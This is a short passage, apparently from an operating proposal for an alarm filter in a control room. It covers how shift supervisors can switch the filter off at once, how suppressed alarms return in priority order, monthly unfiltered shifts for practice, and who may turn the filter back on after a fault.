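Any shift supervisor should be able to switch the filter off at once without asking permission. Alarms still active on the second list should then return to the main list in order of priority, so that they don't arrive as a flood. Running one shift a month without the filter would test this procedure and help operators keep the skills they need during an outage. After a fault, only the people who approved the safety case should be able to turn the filter back on, once they know the cause and have seen the retest results.
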